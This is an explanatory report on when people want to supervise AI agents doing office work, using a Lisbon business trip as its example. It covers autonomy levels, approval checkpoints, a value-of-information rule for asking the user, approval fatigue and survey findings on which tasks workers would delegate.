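# Which office tasks people want to supervise when AI agents can do them, and why: travel booking and other everyday work

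## What an office agent does and how a person can stay involved

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans steps and uses software tools to reach a goal a person has set. A chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, but an agent can also open the airline's site, compare fares, fill in the passenger's name and buy the ticket. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of American workers, similarly defines an agent as a system that designs its own workflow and uses whatever software is available, but takes no physical action. In an office, an agent works with email, calendars, documents, spreadsheets, booking sites and expense forms. Employees can stay involved by watching the agent, settling the plan with it beforehand, or keeping a single decision for themselves.

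As of late 2026, agents of this kind are ordinary office software. Microsoft's agent Cowork sends emails, schedules and declines meetings, builds documents and spreadsheets, and can start a task at set times or when a message arrives (*Copilot Cowork overview*, Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes how the agent also works on websites, clicking, scrolling and typing much as a person would. In November, Microsoft (2026) gave preview customers a version that splits a complex request among several helper agents, and a feature that suggests tasks to hand over based on a user's mail, meetings and chats. The same month, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced the first roll-out of Autopilot, which *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) describes as an always-on agent. These are mostly a vendor's accounts of its own products, but *Work Agents* (Xu, Du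 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, also reports that the leading agents can carry work across several days and sessions, given suitable orchestration.

Many of the experiments on supervision used weaker agents than today's. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a research prototype in April and May 2025. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) started from tests of office and computer work on which models often succeeded only 30% to 60% of the time. Checking an agent that fails about half its tasks is different from checking one that rarely fails, so the date of an experiment matters when interpreting its results.

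### One business trip in eight steps

Suppose an account manager in Manchester has to see a customer in Lisbon on a Tuesday morning. She types one sentence asking an agent to arrange the trip. The work takes eight steps, and she could keep part of each one for herself.

| Step | What the agent does | What she could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Reads her calendar, finds the customer's address, works out when she must arrive | The purpose of the trip, and wishes that no file contains |
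| Travel policy | Looks up fare limits, permitted hotels and who must sign off | The judgement on a borderline case; asking for an exception |
| Search | Collects flights and rooms from several sites | Instructions on where to look |
| Shortlist | Cuts the results to three or four and sets out the differences | The criteria, and a look at what fell out |
| Choice | Recommends one option, or picks it | The pick itself |
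| Payment | Fills in names and card details, presses the button | The card, or the last yes |
| Changes | Watches for delays, finds another flight, rebooks | Whether to pay a fee, travel later or drop the trip |
| Expense claim | Gathers receipts, converts currencies, files the form | The declaration that the costs are genuine |

Mistakes do more harm at some steps than at others. A poor search wastes a few minutes, while a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day wastes the fare. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists reversibility among the properties that should determine how tightly people control delegated work. Its examples apply easily to office work. A person can discard a drafted email but cannot recall one sent to a customer.

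They also list subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Whether a fare exceeds the company's limit is mostly a question of fact. But only the traveller can say whether she prefers a six o'clock flight to a night away from home, and even a competent agent could choose wrongly if she has never told it.

Making the shortlist is part of the decision, even though it looks like clerical work. An agent that drops every flight with a change in Madrid has ruled out those options before she sees anything. If she makes the final choice but gives no thought to the criteria for the shortlist, she may have less control over the decision than she thinks.

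### Doing the work and deciding

Delegation means handing a task, or a step of it, to an agent. Supervision means watching, correcting or approving the agent's work. Decision authority is the right to decide what will be done, whoever does the work.

A person can hand over almost all the work and still make the important decision. In the Lisbon trip, the agent may do all the reading, comparing, typing and filing while the account manager spends half a minute choosing the Monday evening flight. The reverse also happens. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed bank staff who still dealt with customers and had to explain loan decisions made by an automated underwriting system.

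Accountability is a separate matter and means having to answer for the outcome to a manager, colleague or customer. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the position of those bank staff, who had to account for decisions they had not made. The account manager would be in a similar but milder position if the agent picked a flight that landed too late for the meeting, because her customer would want an explanation from her. Microsoft also tells people with personal accounts, in its terms of use, that they are responsible for the actions its agent takes on their behalf.

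Researchers use these words differently. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and Xu and colleagues write that the agent is accountable for the result. This usage may be reasonable for discussing whether a system's output meets its specification, but it is misleading for office work, because a finance department cannot call an agent in to justify a hotel bill. It also obscures the arrangement many employees seem to want, in which the agent does the work while they keep the authority.

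### Five roles for the user

How involved a person can stay depends partly on how the developer built the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. The model, the tools and the request stay the same across all five, to show that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper's example is a research report, but the roles fit the trip well enough.

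As an **operator** (level 1), the account manager plans the trip and does most of the work herself. She opens the airline's site, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises the fare rules when she wants it to. The agent does only what she has asked for or approved.

As a **collaborator** (level 2), she shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly. She might book the hotel herself because she knows the neighbourhood, and leave the flights to the agent. She sees its progress throughout and can take over its part at any time.

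As a **consultant** (level 3), she gives advice while the agent leads. It asks whether she would rather fly on Monday evening or early on Tuesday, and what she wants in a hotel. She can comment, request changes and pause the run, but she may be unable to take over.

As an **approver** (level 4), she hears from the agent only when it cannot continue without her, because it needs a password, has hit a failure, or has reached an action that requires her consent. It has already picked the hotel and asks her to approve or reject it. If she rejects it, the agent offers alternatives.

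As an **observer** (level 5), she receives the tickets. She can only read a log of what the agent did or switch it off in an emergency.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because in both the agent does the work and stops now and then to ask her a question. At level 3 it might ask "What matters to you in a hotel?", and she sets the criteria. At level 4 it asks "Shall I book this one?", and she can veto a decision it has mostly made.

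Feng and colleagues assign one level to an agent as a whole, which is a little coarse for a business trip. The same traveller could sensibly be an observer of the search, a consultant on the shortlist and an approver at payment. The role names can also mean something different in other schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes a scale that uses "consultant" for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a human invokes it.

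### The Human Agency Scale

Where Feng and colleagues classify agents, Shao and colleagues classify tasks. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels of human involvement:

- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input for optimal performance.
- **H3:** agent and human form an equal partnership and outperform either alone.
- **H4:** the agent requires human input to complete the task successfully.
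- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Higher numbers on this scale mean more human involvement, the reverse of the autonomy levels. Neither end is better. Converting the currencies on a pile of receipts plausibly belongs at H1. Planning a delicate visit to a customer might belong at H4, since the account manager knows which people at the customer's office are on speaking terms.

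In the survey, workers rated each task twice on a five-point scale. They rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely (their automation desire), and how much collaboration the task would need to be done effectively, from none (H1) to essential (H5). Shao and colleagues treat the second rating as the level of involvement that workers desire, although the wording is about what the task needs, and a person could easily think a task needs her while wishing it did not. Both ratings are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would want rather than what they do with a working agent.

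The scale measures how much a person is involved, not how much authority they keep. A traveller who lets the agent prepare everything and then picks one flight has spent very little time on the task, so she might well answer H2. But she has still kept the decision, and her answer doesn't show that she would let the agent buy the ticket.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do the task well. Reliance is whether the person accepts the agent's work, changes it or overrides it. The two often but not always go together. Suppose the agent reports that the Lisbon hotel allows free cancellation until the day before. The account manager believes it and books without opening the terms, so she both trusts and relies on the agent. A colleague doubts the same report but books anyway because he has a train to catch. A study that recorded only their clicks would miss this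 difference in trust.

Calibrated trust means trusting the agent's work when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. The account manager was right to believe the agent if the cancellation terms are as it reported, but her colleague was right to doubt it if the room turns out to be non-refundable. More trust is therefore not always better. Tomašev and colleagues describe calibration as matching trust to the true capabilities of whoever receives the task, and note that this is hard with current models, which tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

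### Where an agent can stop

A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until a person chooses, corrects or approves something. Checkpoints differ in when they occur and what the person can do. The Magentic-UI prototype, built at Microsoft Research, includes most of these types, and Mozannar and colleagues illustrate them with the example of an employee booking a shuttle to work.

Before the agent does anything, the employee corrects the booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot in an editable plan. Settling the plan together like this is called **co-planning**. It is useful because misunderstandings are easy to fix at this stage and the user can add something the agent had no way of knowing, such as which site is the right one. While the agent works, the employee interrupts it and selects a different seat in the agent's own browser, which Mozannar and colleagues call co-tasking. The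 agent then stops for the payment details and for approval of the booking. Afterwards, the employee reviews the agent's actions to verify that it booked the right shuttle.

The employee who interrupts the agent over the seat is supervising it, but the interruption is not a checkpoint, because the agent would have continued if the employee had been looking elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of control reactive. It works only if the person is watching at the right moment, and someone who has to watch the whole run gains little by delegating it.

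Under **step approval**, the agent stops to ask permission before each action. Zhou and colleagues say long agent tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, so booking a trip this way could mean 30 requests, most of them about harmless clicks. So many requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to what they approve. Feng and colleagues similarly worry that approvers may drift into "meaningless rubber stamping".

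**Final approval** is a single checkpoint before the action that commits the user, in this case payment. It differs from what Zhou and colleagues call confirming at the end, where the user inspects the result after the agent has finished. The difference hardly matters for a spreadsheet, but an agent booking a flight will already have paid by then. An agent can also stop at a few chosen points along the way, for instance once it has fixed the dates and again when it has a shortlist. Zhou and colleagues designed their model to place such intermediate stops.

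An agent that stops only for consequential actions has to recognise them. In Magentic-UI, the developer labels each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent proceeds with actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling a page, and stops before those that always are, such as uploading a file. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, because one click might open a photograph of a hotel room and another might pay for the room. In such cases, a second language model decides whether the user must approve the action.

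Commercial products mix these arrangements, and their descriptions do not always make the defaults clear. According to the overview of Cowork, the user approves each action before it happens. Microsoft's more detailed instructions limit approval requests to sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting a message, with a risk level attached to those of medium or high risk. Users can also choose "Approve & Remember" instead of plain approval. A user-forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026), covers a setting that lets the agent act automatically. Two employees can therefore supervise the same agent quite differently because of a setting, even though one of them may never have opened it.

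## Theory: when a check is worth making and why people hold back

A developer can put a checkpoint almost anywhere in a task, but every stop takes some of the user's time. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the benefit of a stop against that time. It can't fully explain what people want, though, because some would like to stay involved even when a check gains them nothing. Psychological accounts of delegation cover more of people's reasons, but less precisely.

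### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes four factors that affect how much of a task people would delegate to AI. **Motivation** covers how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it, and values it. **Difficulty** covers the social skill, creativity, effort and expertise the task demands, and confidence in the human who would otherwise do it. **Risk** covers whether someone must answer for a failure, how easily an unpredictable situation could cause one, and how much harm it would do. **Trust** covers whether the person believes the AI can do the task reliably and will act in their interests, and how much they need to understand its reasons.

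They tested the framework on 992 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person rated one task from a list of 100 and then chose among four arrangements: no AI, a human leading with help from AI, AI leading but asking the human for suggestions or confirmation, and full automation. About half answered for themselves, and the rest imagined asking a qualified person to do the task.

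People most often chose to lead the task themselves with AI help. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more on a scale where 4 meant full automation. Trust was most closely linked to delegation. Belief in the AI's ability correlated with delegation at 0.52 among people answering for themselves and 0.59 in the other group. People were less willing to delegate tasks that called for social skill or creativity, with correlations between about −0.2 and −0.3. The need for an explanation made no clear difference, and neither did any component of motivation or risk once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons.

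Even a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Each person rated their trust and chose the arrangement within a few minutes, so a general liking for AI could have raised both answers. Because each person rated only one task, Lubars and Tan could not separate that liking from views about the task.

The result for risk is easy to misread, because someone facing a risky task might happily let the AI lead as long as it stops for confirmation. Risk may also matter mainly in combination with trust, since people have little reason to avoid an agent that never makes mistakes, however large the potential loss. Lubars and Tan had too little data to look for such combinations.

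One comparison in their survey suggests that trust isn't the only thing that affects how much people delegate. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, where the AI leads and asks, while reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8. Respondents rated the AI's ability at the two tasks fairly similarly, at 3.6 and 3.2 out of 5, but they rated enjoyment at 2.6 for the meeting and 4.8 for the stories. Each average comes from only about five people, so this is weak evidence. The survey also predates today's agents and didn't include travel booking. It is more useful now as a list of possible reasons for holding back than as a guide to how common each one is.

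### A rule for asking or proceeding

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated the decision to interrupt a user as a calculation. It described LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was intermediate, and drafted an appointment if it was high. An unnecessary question bothers people less than an unwanted appointment, but asking only slows them down when they do want the appointment. The best thresholds between these responses therefore depend on how bad each mistake would be. The more absorbed the user is in other work, the surer the program should also be before it intervenes.

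Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. The value of information is how much an answer is likely to improve a decision. Their agent assigns probabilities to the things a user might want and works out the best action. It then simulates the possible answers to a question and works out the best action for each. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, the agent saw five of a traveller's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. Across all their tests, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

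Their formula has no place for a user who looks at a mistake and approves it anyway. That happens in offices, so a simple rule for office work should allow for it. The agent should ask if

**p·d·L + q·g > c**

where

- **p** is the chance that the agent has made an error
- **d** is the chance that the person catches the error when the agent stops
- **L** is the loss if nobody catches it
- **q** is the chance that the person would have chosen another option
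- **g** is how much better that option would be for them
- **c** is the cost of the interruption.

If the agent proceeds without asking, the person loses p·L on average from errors and another q·g from not getting the option they would have picked. If the agent stops, the person gets their preferred option, but some errors remain, with an average loss of p·(1 − d)·L, and the stop itself adds c. Stopping therefore reduces the total loss by p·d·L + q·g − c, and is worthwhile when that is positive.

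The rule distinguishes errors, such as a ticket for the wrong day, from correct bookings that the traveller would not have chosen. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its prompts have the model score its confidence in an action separately from the chance that the request did not specify something the user cares about.

The second term counts only if the stop shows her some alternatives, and not just one flight with an "Approve" button.

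### A flight and a receipt

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. Nobody has measured them.

| | Paying for a flight | Filing a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance the person catches it (d) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss if nobody does (L) | $500 | $10 |
| Chance of preferring another option (q) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value of that difference (g) | $40 | not applicable |
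| Cost of the interruption (c) | $3 | $1 |
| Value of asking | $9 + $12 = $21 | $0.18 |
| What the agent should do | Ask | Proceed |

The agent makes errors equally often in both cases, but it should ask about the flight because more money is at stake and the traveller may want a different one. More than half of the $21 comes from her preferences rather than from catching errors.

If a mistake on the receipt would lose $10, stopping for a check would be justified only if the agent got more than about one receipt in six wrong. With a 3% error rate, the potential loss would have to exceed about $56. So a company could reasonably let an agent file taxi receipts unattended and still have it stop for a large hotel bill.

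L depends on what happens after the mistake. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day and the traveller reads her confirmation email, she may lose only a few minutes to a wrong booking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that takes later corrections into account. When a simulated user could easily correct an answer afterwards, the agent often calculated that asking first had no benefit. In office work, this applies only if somebody notices the mistake while it is still easy to fix.

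The value of d depends on what the person can see. A payment page shows a wrong date but not a cheaper fare that the agent missed. Tomašev and colleagues include verifiability, the ease of checking an outcome, among the properties that should guide delegation. When a person can barely tell good work from bad, d is close to zero and asking for approval catches very little, even if the possible loss is large.

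### What a more reliable agent changes

Suppose the agent's error rate on flights falls from 3% to 0.3%. The first term drops from $9 to 90 cents, but the second is still $12, so the agent should still ask this traveller, even if it never made an error. For a colleague who doesn't care which flight he takes, q is zero, and the stop is worth less than $3 once the error rate falls below 1%. As agents improve, people should need fewer checks for mistakes but may still make as many choices.

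A good agent could ask less often by learning what people like, but only where they already have a preference. If the account manager has taken the evening flight on each of her last ten trips, the agent hardly needs to ask, and q falls.

*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that consumers often have no well-defined preference beforehand and construct one while choosing. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what was already there. On this view, the account manager may not know whether she would pay $40 more to avoid a change in Madrid until she sees the two flights side by side, so questioning her beforehand would not produce a dependable answer.

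In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The researchers asked about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions outright. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after an explanation.

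This is decent evidence that people can't specify everything in advance, but weaker evidence that the preferences they form are worth much, because the purchase was imaginary and any written answer counted as a preference. If the display creates the preference, a traveller might have been just as happy with the first flight had she never seen the second, and g would be smaller than her choice suggests. Asking people after the trip how satisfied they were would help settle this.

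Experience probably matters too. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences mainly when they are new to a domain. On that view, the account manager would need a proper shortlist for her first trip to Lisbon but might not need one for her twentieth.

A more capable agent will not necessarily ask about such things. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, general-purpose reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions at higher levels of reasoning effort. Developers who want an agent to leave users room to choose may have to design it to do so.

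### What frequent questions do to attention

The rule assumes that c is the same for every question, but some questions are more of a nuisance than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question an agent asks as one unit of effort, adding up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the user has already answered it. In pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, this measure matched human judgments of which conversation took more effort 75% of the time.

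They then limited eight language models to between one and three questions per task, in simulated customer service and shopping. The limits reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Many of the extra questions evidently weren't worth the user's attention, though on an expensive task, losing 6% to 14% of the score could still outweigh the attention saved. The limits also didn't apply to confirmations that the service's own rules required. The result is a good reason to ask fewer clarifying questions, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely skip the final approval before payment.

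Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking more questions can make an agent do worse. On simulated household tasks, their agent satisfied about six percentage points more of the user's preferences than one that always asked.

Frequent requests may also lower d through approval fatigue. This is more worrying because the loss is invisible. Some evidence comes from reviews of code written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the average number of comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

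But Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates during the period. If the code got better, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permission requests, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Click records alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

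If attention wears out, a pointless checkpoint does harm beyond its own interruption. Suppose a string of receipt approvals makes the account manager careless, and her chance of spotting an error on the flight payment falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The error-catching value of that later checkpoint then drops from $9 to $4.50. The rule doesn't account for this because it applies to each checkpoint separately. The model that Zhou and colleagues tested covers a whole task, but it is designed to save time, not to preserve attention.

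### Motives the rule leaves out

A recent survey suggests that people care about more than the outcome and the time it takes, which are the only two factors in the rule. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about nine scenarios each, from a set of 45 covering everyday life and work. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after controlling for their trust in the agent and the money they expected to save. This is a correlation between questionnaire answers, but it suggests that people are reluctant to automate for reasons beyond fear of mistakes.

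**Enjoyment** is the simplest of these motives. Some people like comparing hotels, so for them the work of choosing is partly a benefit. A checkpoint may not satisfy them, because approving a finished itinerary is not much like planning a trip. They may prefer to do the whole step themselves.

**Keeping skills** is a motive that plays out over months, so a rule about a single decision can't capture it. Someone who stops reading fare conditions may eventually be unable to tell when the agent has misread them, which would lower d. The closest motive in Lubars and Tan's survey, the wish to master a task, had no significant link with delegation. This is only weak evidence against skill-keeping as a motive, because wanting to learn a new skill is not quite the same as being afraid to lose an old one.

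**Answering for the result** is only partly covered by the rule. The account manager's embarrassment over a late flight counts towards L. But she may also have to justify a booking that went well, which is hard if she never saw the alternatives. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an organisation may include a person merely to absorb the blame. Such an approval step could suit the employer even if the employee has almost no chance of catching an error.

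Lubars and Tan found no reliable link between accountability and delegation. However, they asked respondents whether someone needs to be held accountable if the task fails, not whether the respondent would be, so their survey could easily miss the pressure on an employee whose own name is on the expense claim. Interviews with people who are held responsible for decisions they did not make are better evidence on this point.

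**Wanting to decide for its own sake** is the hardest motive to identify. A person may value making the choice even if she would pick what the agent recommends, and later experiments test whether people value a say in the outcome in this way. One could add a term *v* for this value to the left side of the rule, but unless researchers measure *v* separately, a large enough *v* could explain any refusal to delegate.

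Some people hold back because they are uncomfortable sharing personal data, one of the reasons for rejecting automation that Wheeler and colleagues offered in their survey. No checkpoint can address this discomfort, because an agent may already have read the calendar and the inbox by the time it stops to ask about a flight. In the same survey, privacy concern did not independently predict how much automation people wanted, so it may matter less than their complaints suggest.

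### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations often predict the same behaviour. A traveller who insists on seeing the shortlist may be looking for errors, hoping for a better flight, preparing to explain the choice to her manager, or enjoying the task. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher has to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
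|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | People check less once they learn that the agent is reliable, or that mistakes are free to undo | They check just as much whatever the error rate or the stakes |
| Getting a preferred option | People often change the agent's pick when they see alternatives, and are more satisfied afterwards | They nearly always keep the pick, or change it and are no happier |
| Enjoyment | People keep the tasks they like and hand over dull ones with similar stakes | How much they like a task does not predict whether they keep it |
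| Keeping skills | People hold on to tasks they expect to do unaided later, and let go of those they won't | They hold on equally to skills they will never need again |
| Answering for the result | People stay more involved when they know they must explain the outcome | Telling them that someone else will answer for it changes nothing |
| Deciding for its own sake | People give up money or quality to choose, with errors, fit and blame held equal | The wish to choose disappears once those are equal |

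Asking people for their reasons is a weaker test, because they may not know them and because "I want to check for mistakes" probably sounds more respectable at work than "I like choosing hotels". Testing with an agent that never errs doesn't settle the question either, since a traveller who still wants to choose her flight may only want the evening departure. To show that she values the choice itself, an experimenter would have to give her the evening departure whether or not she chooses, and see whether she still pays to choose.

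## Surveys: which tasks people say they would hand over

Two large American surveys asked people how much of each task they would want an AI to do. In both, people would typically let an AI do a fair amount of the work but seldom all of it. The surveys are less informative about what people want to keep for themselves, because neither asked directly who should make the final decision.

### What American workers wanted automated

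Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 and published the answers as a database called WORKBank. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. The researchers kept tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. The final database covers 844 tasks. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well the agents of the time could do each task and how much human involvement it would need.

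Workers' average desire for automation was above 3 on the five-point scale for 46.1% of the tasks. Shao and colleagues call this a positive attitude, but a 3 meant "moderately", and the share of tasks that count as wanted depends heavily on the cutoff. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 ("slightly") or less. When the researchers sorted tasks by desire and capability, nearly 56% counted as high in desire, presumably because that group included tasks averaging exactly 3. It is safer to say that the average answer was between "slightly" and "a lot" for about 87% of tasks.

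Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more could tick reasons for it. The most common was freeing up time for higher-value work, cited in 69.4% of these responses. Tedium and better quality were each cited in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. Most of these are reasons to get rid of the labour, and they don't show whether the same people would also give up the decisions involved.

Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, and enjoyment accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how tasks ranked. This is still better evidence that enjoyment matters than Lubars and Tan's survey, which found no clear link, because these workers rated their own work and the researchers could compare far more tasks. However, the questionnaire asked about job loss and enjoyment just before it asked about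 automation, which may have encouraged consistent answers and inflated the correlations.

Fear of losing one's job is a different kind of reason from those that justify a checkpoint. A payroll clerk who expects an agent to replace her gains little from approving its work, unless approving it becomes her job. She might also exaggerate how much supervision the agent needs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that worries about job security or surveillance may have kept some workers from answering honestly.

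The experts' ratings of what agents could do correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted them to do. For 31.6% of tasks, the experts thought agents were capable but workers' desire was low. For another 12.6%, both were low. If agents can now do every task on the list and workers' views haven't changed, workers would rather agents didn't do about 44% of them.

### Office tasks at both ends

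The table gives some of the office tasks from the top 20 and bottom 20 in WORKBank.

| Task | Who rated it | Average desire (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments with clients | Tax preparers | 5.00 |
| Issuing and recording corrections to pay | Payroll clerks | 4.60 |
| Keeping a database of customer accounts | Online merchants | 4.50 |
| Calculating revenue, sales and expenses | Online merchants | 4.40 |
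| Writing to people about licensing decisions | Compliance officers | 4.25 |
| Preparing and examining accounts for accuracy | Accountants and auditors | 1.75 |
| Setting procedures or schedules for clerical staff and tracking their work | Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.67 |
| Classifying and cataloguing library materials | Librarians | 1.67 |
| Writing articles and newsletters | Editors | 1.60 |
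| Asking potential vendors whether materials are available | Logistics analysts | 1.50 |

The rankings give some support to the idea that people will hand over record-keeping but keep writing and dealing with others. Record-keeping dominates the top 20 tasks, and tasks done by editors and graphic designers make up much of the bottom 20. In the arts, design and media sector, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One art director wanted help with tedious workflow but "No content creation."

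Some answers don't fit this pattern. Cataloguing seems very routine, but librarians wanted to keep it. Research scientists were willing to hand over a task that includes approving operational budgets, rating it 4.17 on average, though this sounds like authority people would want to keep. Tax preparers would hand over scheduling appointments, while administrative assistants would keep scheduling for their colleagues. Perhaps the assistants see that scheduling as a matter of authority, and the tax preparers see theirs as simple calendar entry.

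These rankings may instead be mostly noise. The survey collected 7,016 ratings before the researchers dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants, so the 844 tasks averaged at most about eight ratings each. Some extreme averages, such as 4.67 and 1.67, could come from just three ratings, though also from six or nine.

Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted a task automated, after adjusting for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Tasks can still matter, but people disagree so much about the same task that an average needs many ratings to be reliable. The estimates imply that only about 30% of the variation among the averages reflects real differences between tasks when eight people rate each task, and about 17% when four do. Tax preparers' perfect 5.00 for scheduling clients' appointments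 would almost certainly drop if more of them answered.

The researchers reran the check on 238 tasks with a stronger signal. They chose tasks on which workers agreed with each other and whose averages were far from the overall mean. The share rose to about 40%, but choosing tasks this way would raise it even if much of the pattern were chance. The broad groups in WORKBank are therefore more believable than the rank of any single task.

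Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for why people disagree so much about the same task in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* They put the two WORKBank questions to 202 American workers, who gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks. They also asked the workers how pointless each task felt, using five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as "I perform this task only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances."

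People whose pointlessness score for a task was one standard deviation higher rated their desire for automation 0.39 points higher, on average, and the need for collaboration 0.22 points lower, both on five-point scales. The researchers' model held the task constant, so it compared people who feel differently about the same task. For example, one librarian may consider cataloguing central to the profession while another considers it just typing. This fits the large disagreements in WORKBank.

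When asked what kind of AI they wanted for the tasks they found most pointless, workers leaned towards fast, simple and decisive systems and cared less about explanations. This is a little worrying for supervision, because the tasks people most want to stop thinking about are not necessarily the ones that need the least checking. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents both scored high for pointlessness, and mistakes in either can be expensive. Ghia and colleagues also note that a task that feels meaningless may still serve compliance or accountability.

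Developers aren't necessarily automating the tasks people dislike, either. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same 202 workers and used an index based on patents to estimate which tasks AI is likely to affect. Workers associated the tasks that AI is more likely to affect with happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. The main analysis relied on ratings that a language model generated for some 10,000 tasks, but the human ratings alone gave the same result on six of the seven dimensions that distinguished these tasks from others. The exception was whether a task requires creativity, so that part of the finding is less certain.

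### Collaboration needed and collaboration wanted

On WORKBank's Human Agency Scale, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3, an equal partnership. Editors were the only occupation to choose H5, essential human involvement, most often. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts did for 47.5% of tasks, and a level two steps higher for 16.4%, according to the project page of Shao and colleagues.

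Shao and colleagues describe this as workers preferring more human agency than experts consider technically necessary. But workers rated how much collaboration a task needs, which may be more than they want to give. The experts used the same scale, so the 47.5% comes from comparing the two groups' opinions about what a task requires. Workers know the awkward cases that task descriptions leave out, while the experts know more about agents.

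On about a quarter of tasks, workers chose less human involvement than the experts did, and on 26.9% the two groups agreed. Public relations specialists most often chose H3 where the experts chose H4, and aerospace engineers chose H3 where the experts chose H5. Bookkeeping clerks chose more human involvement than the experts, with H2 against H1, and financial examiners differed by much more, with H4 against H1. Each task had only a few ratings, so some of these differences must be due to chance.

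The order of the questions probably encouraged people to think about need. Before rating collaboration, workers considered how much the task involved physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specialist knowledge and dealing with people. Those who then answered 3 or more could tick reasons. One reason, that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control", comes much closer to measuring a wish for authority than the H level does. Another was that the work needs validation to ensure quality, which a person could tick without wanting to decide anything.

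In the recorded interviews, one worker imagined AI as a research assistant but added, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." This explanation suggests that a more accurate assistant would need less reviewing, and the worker might be glad to stop. On the Human Agency Scale, however, the same worker might look like someone who values partnership.

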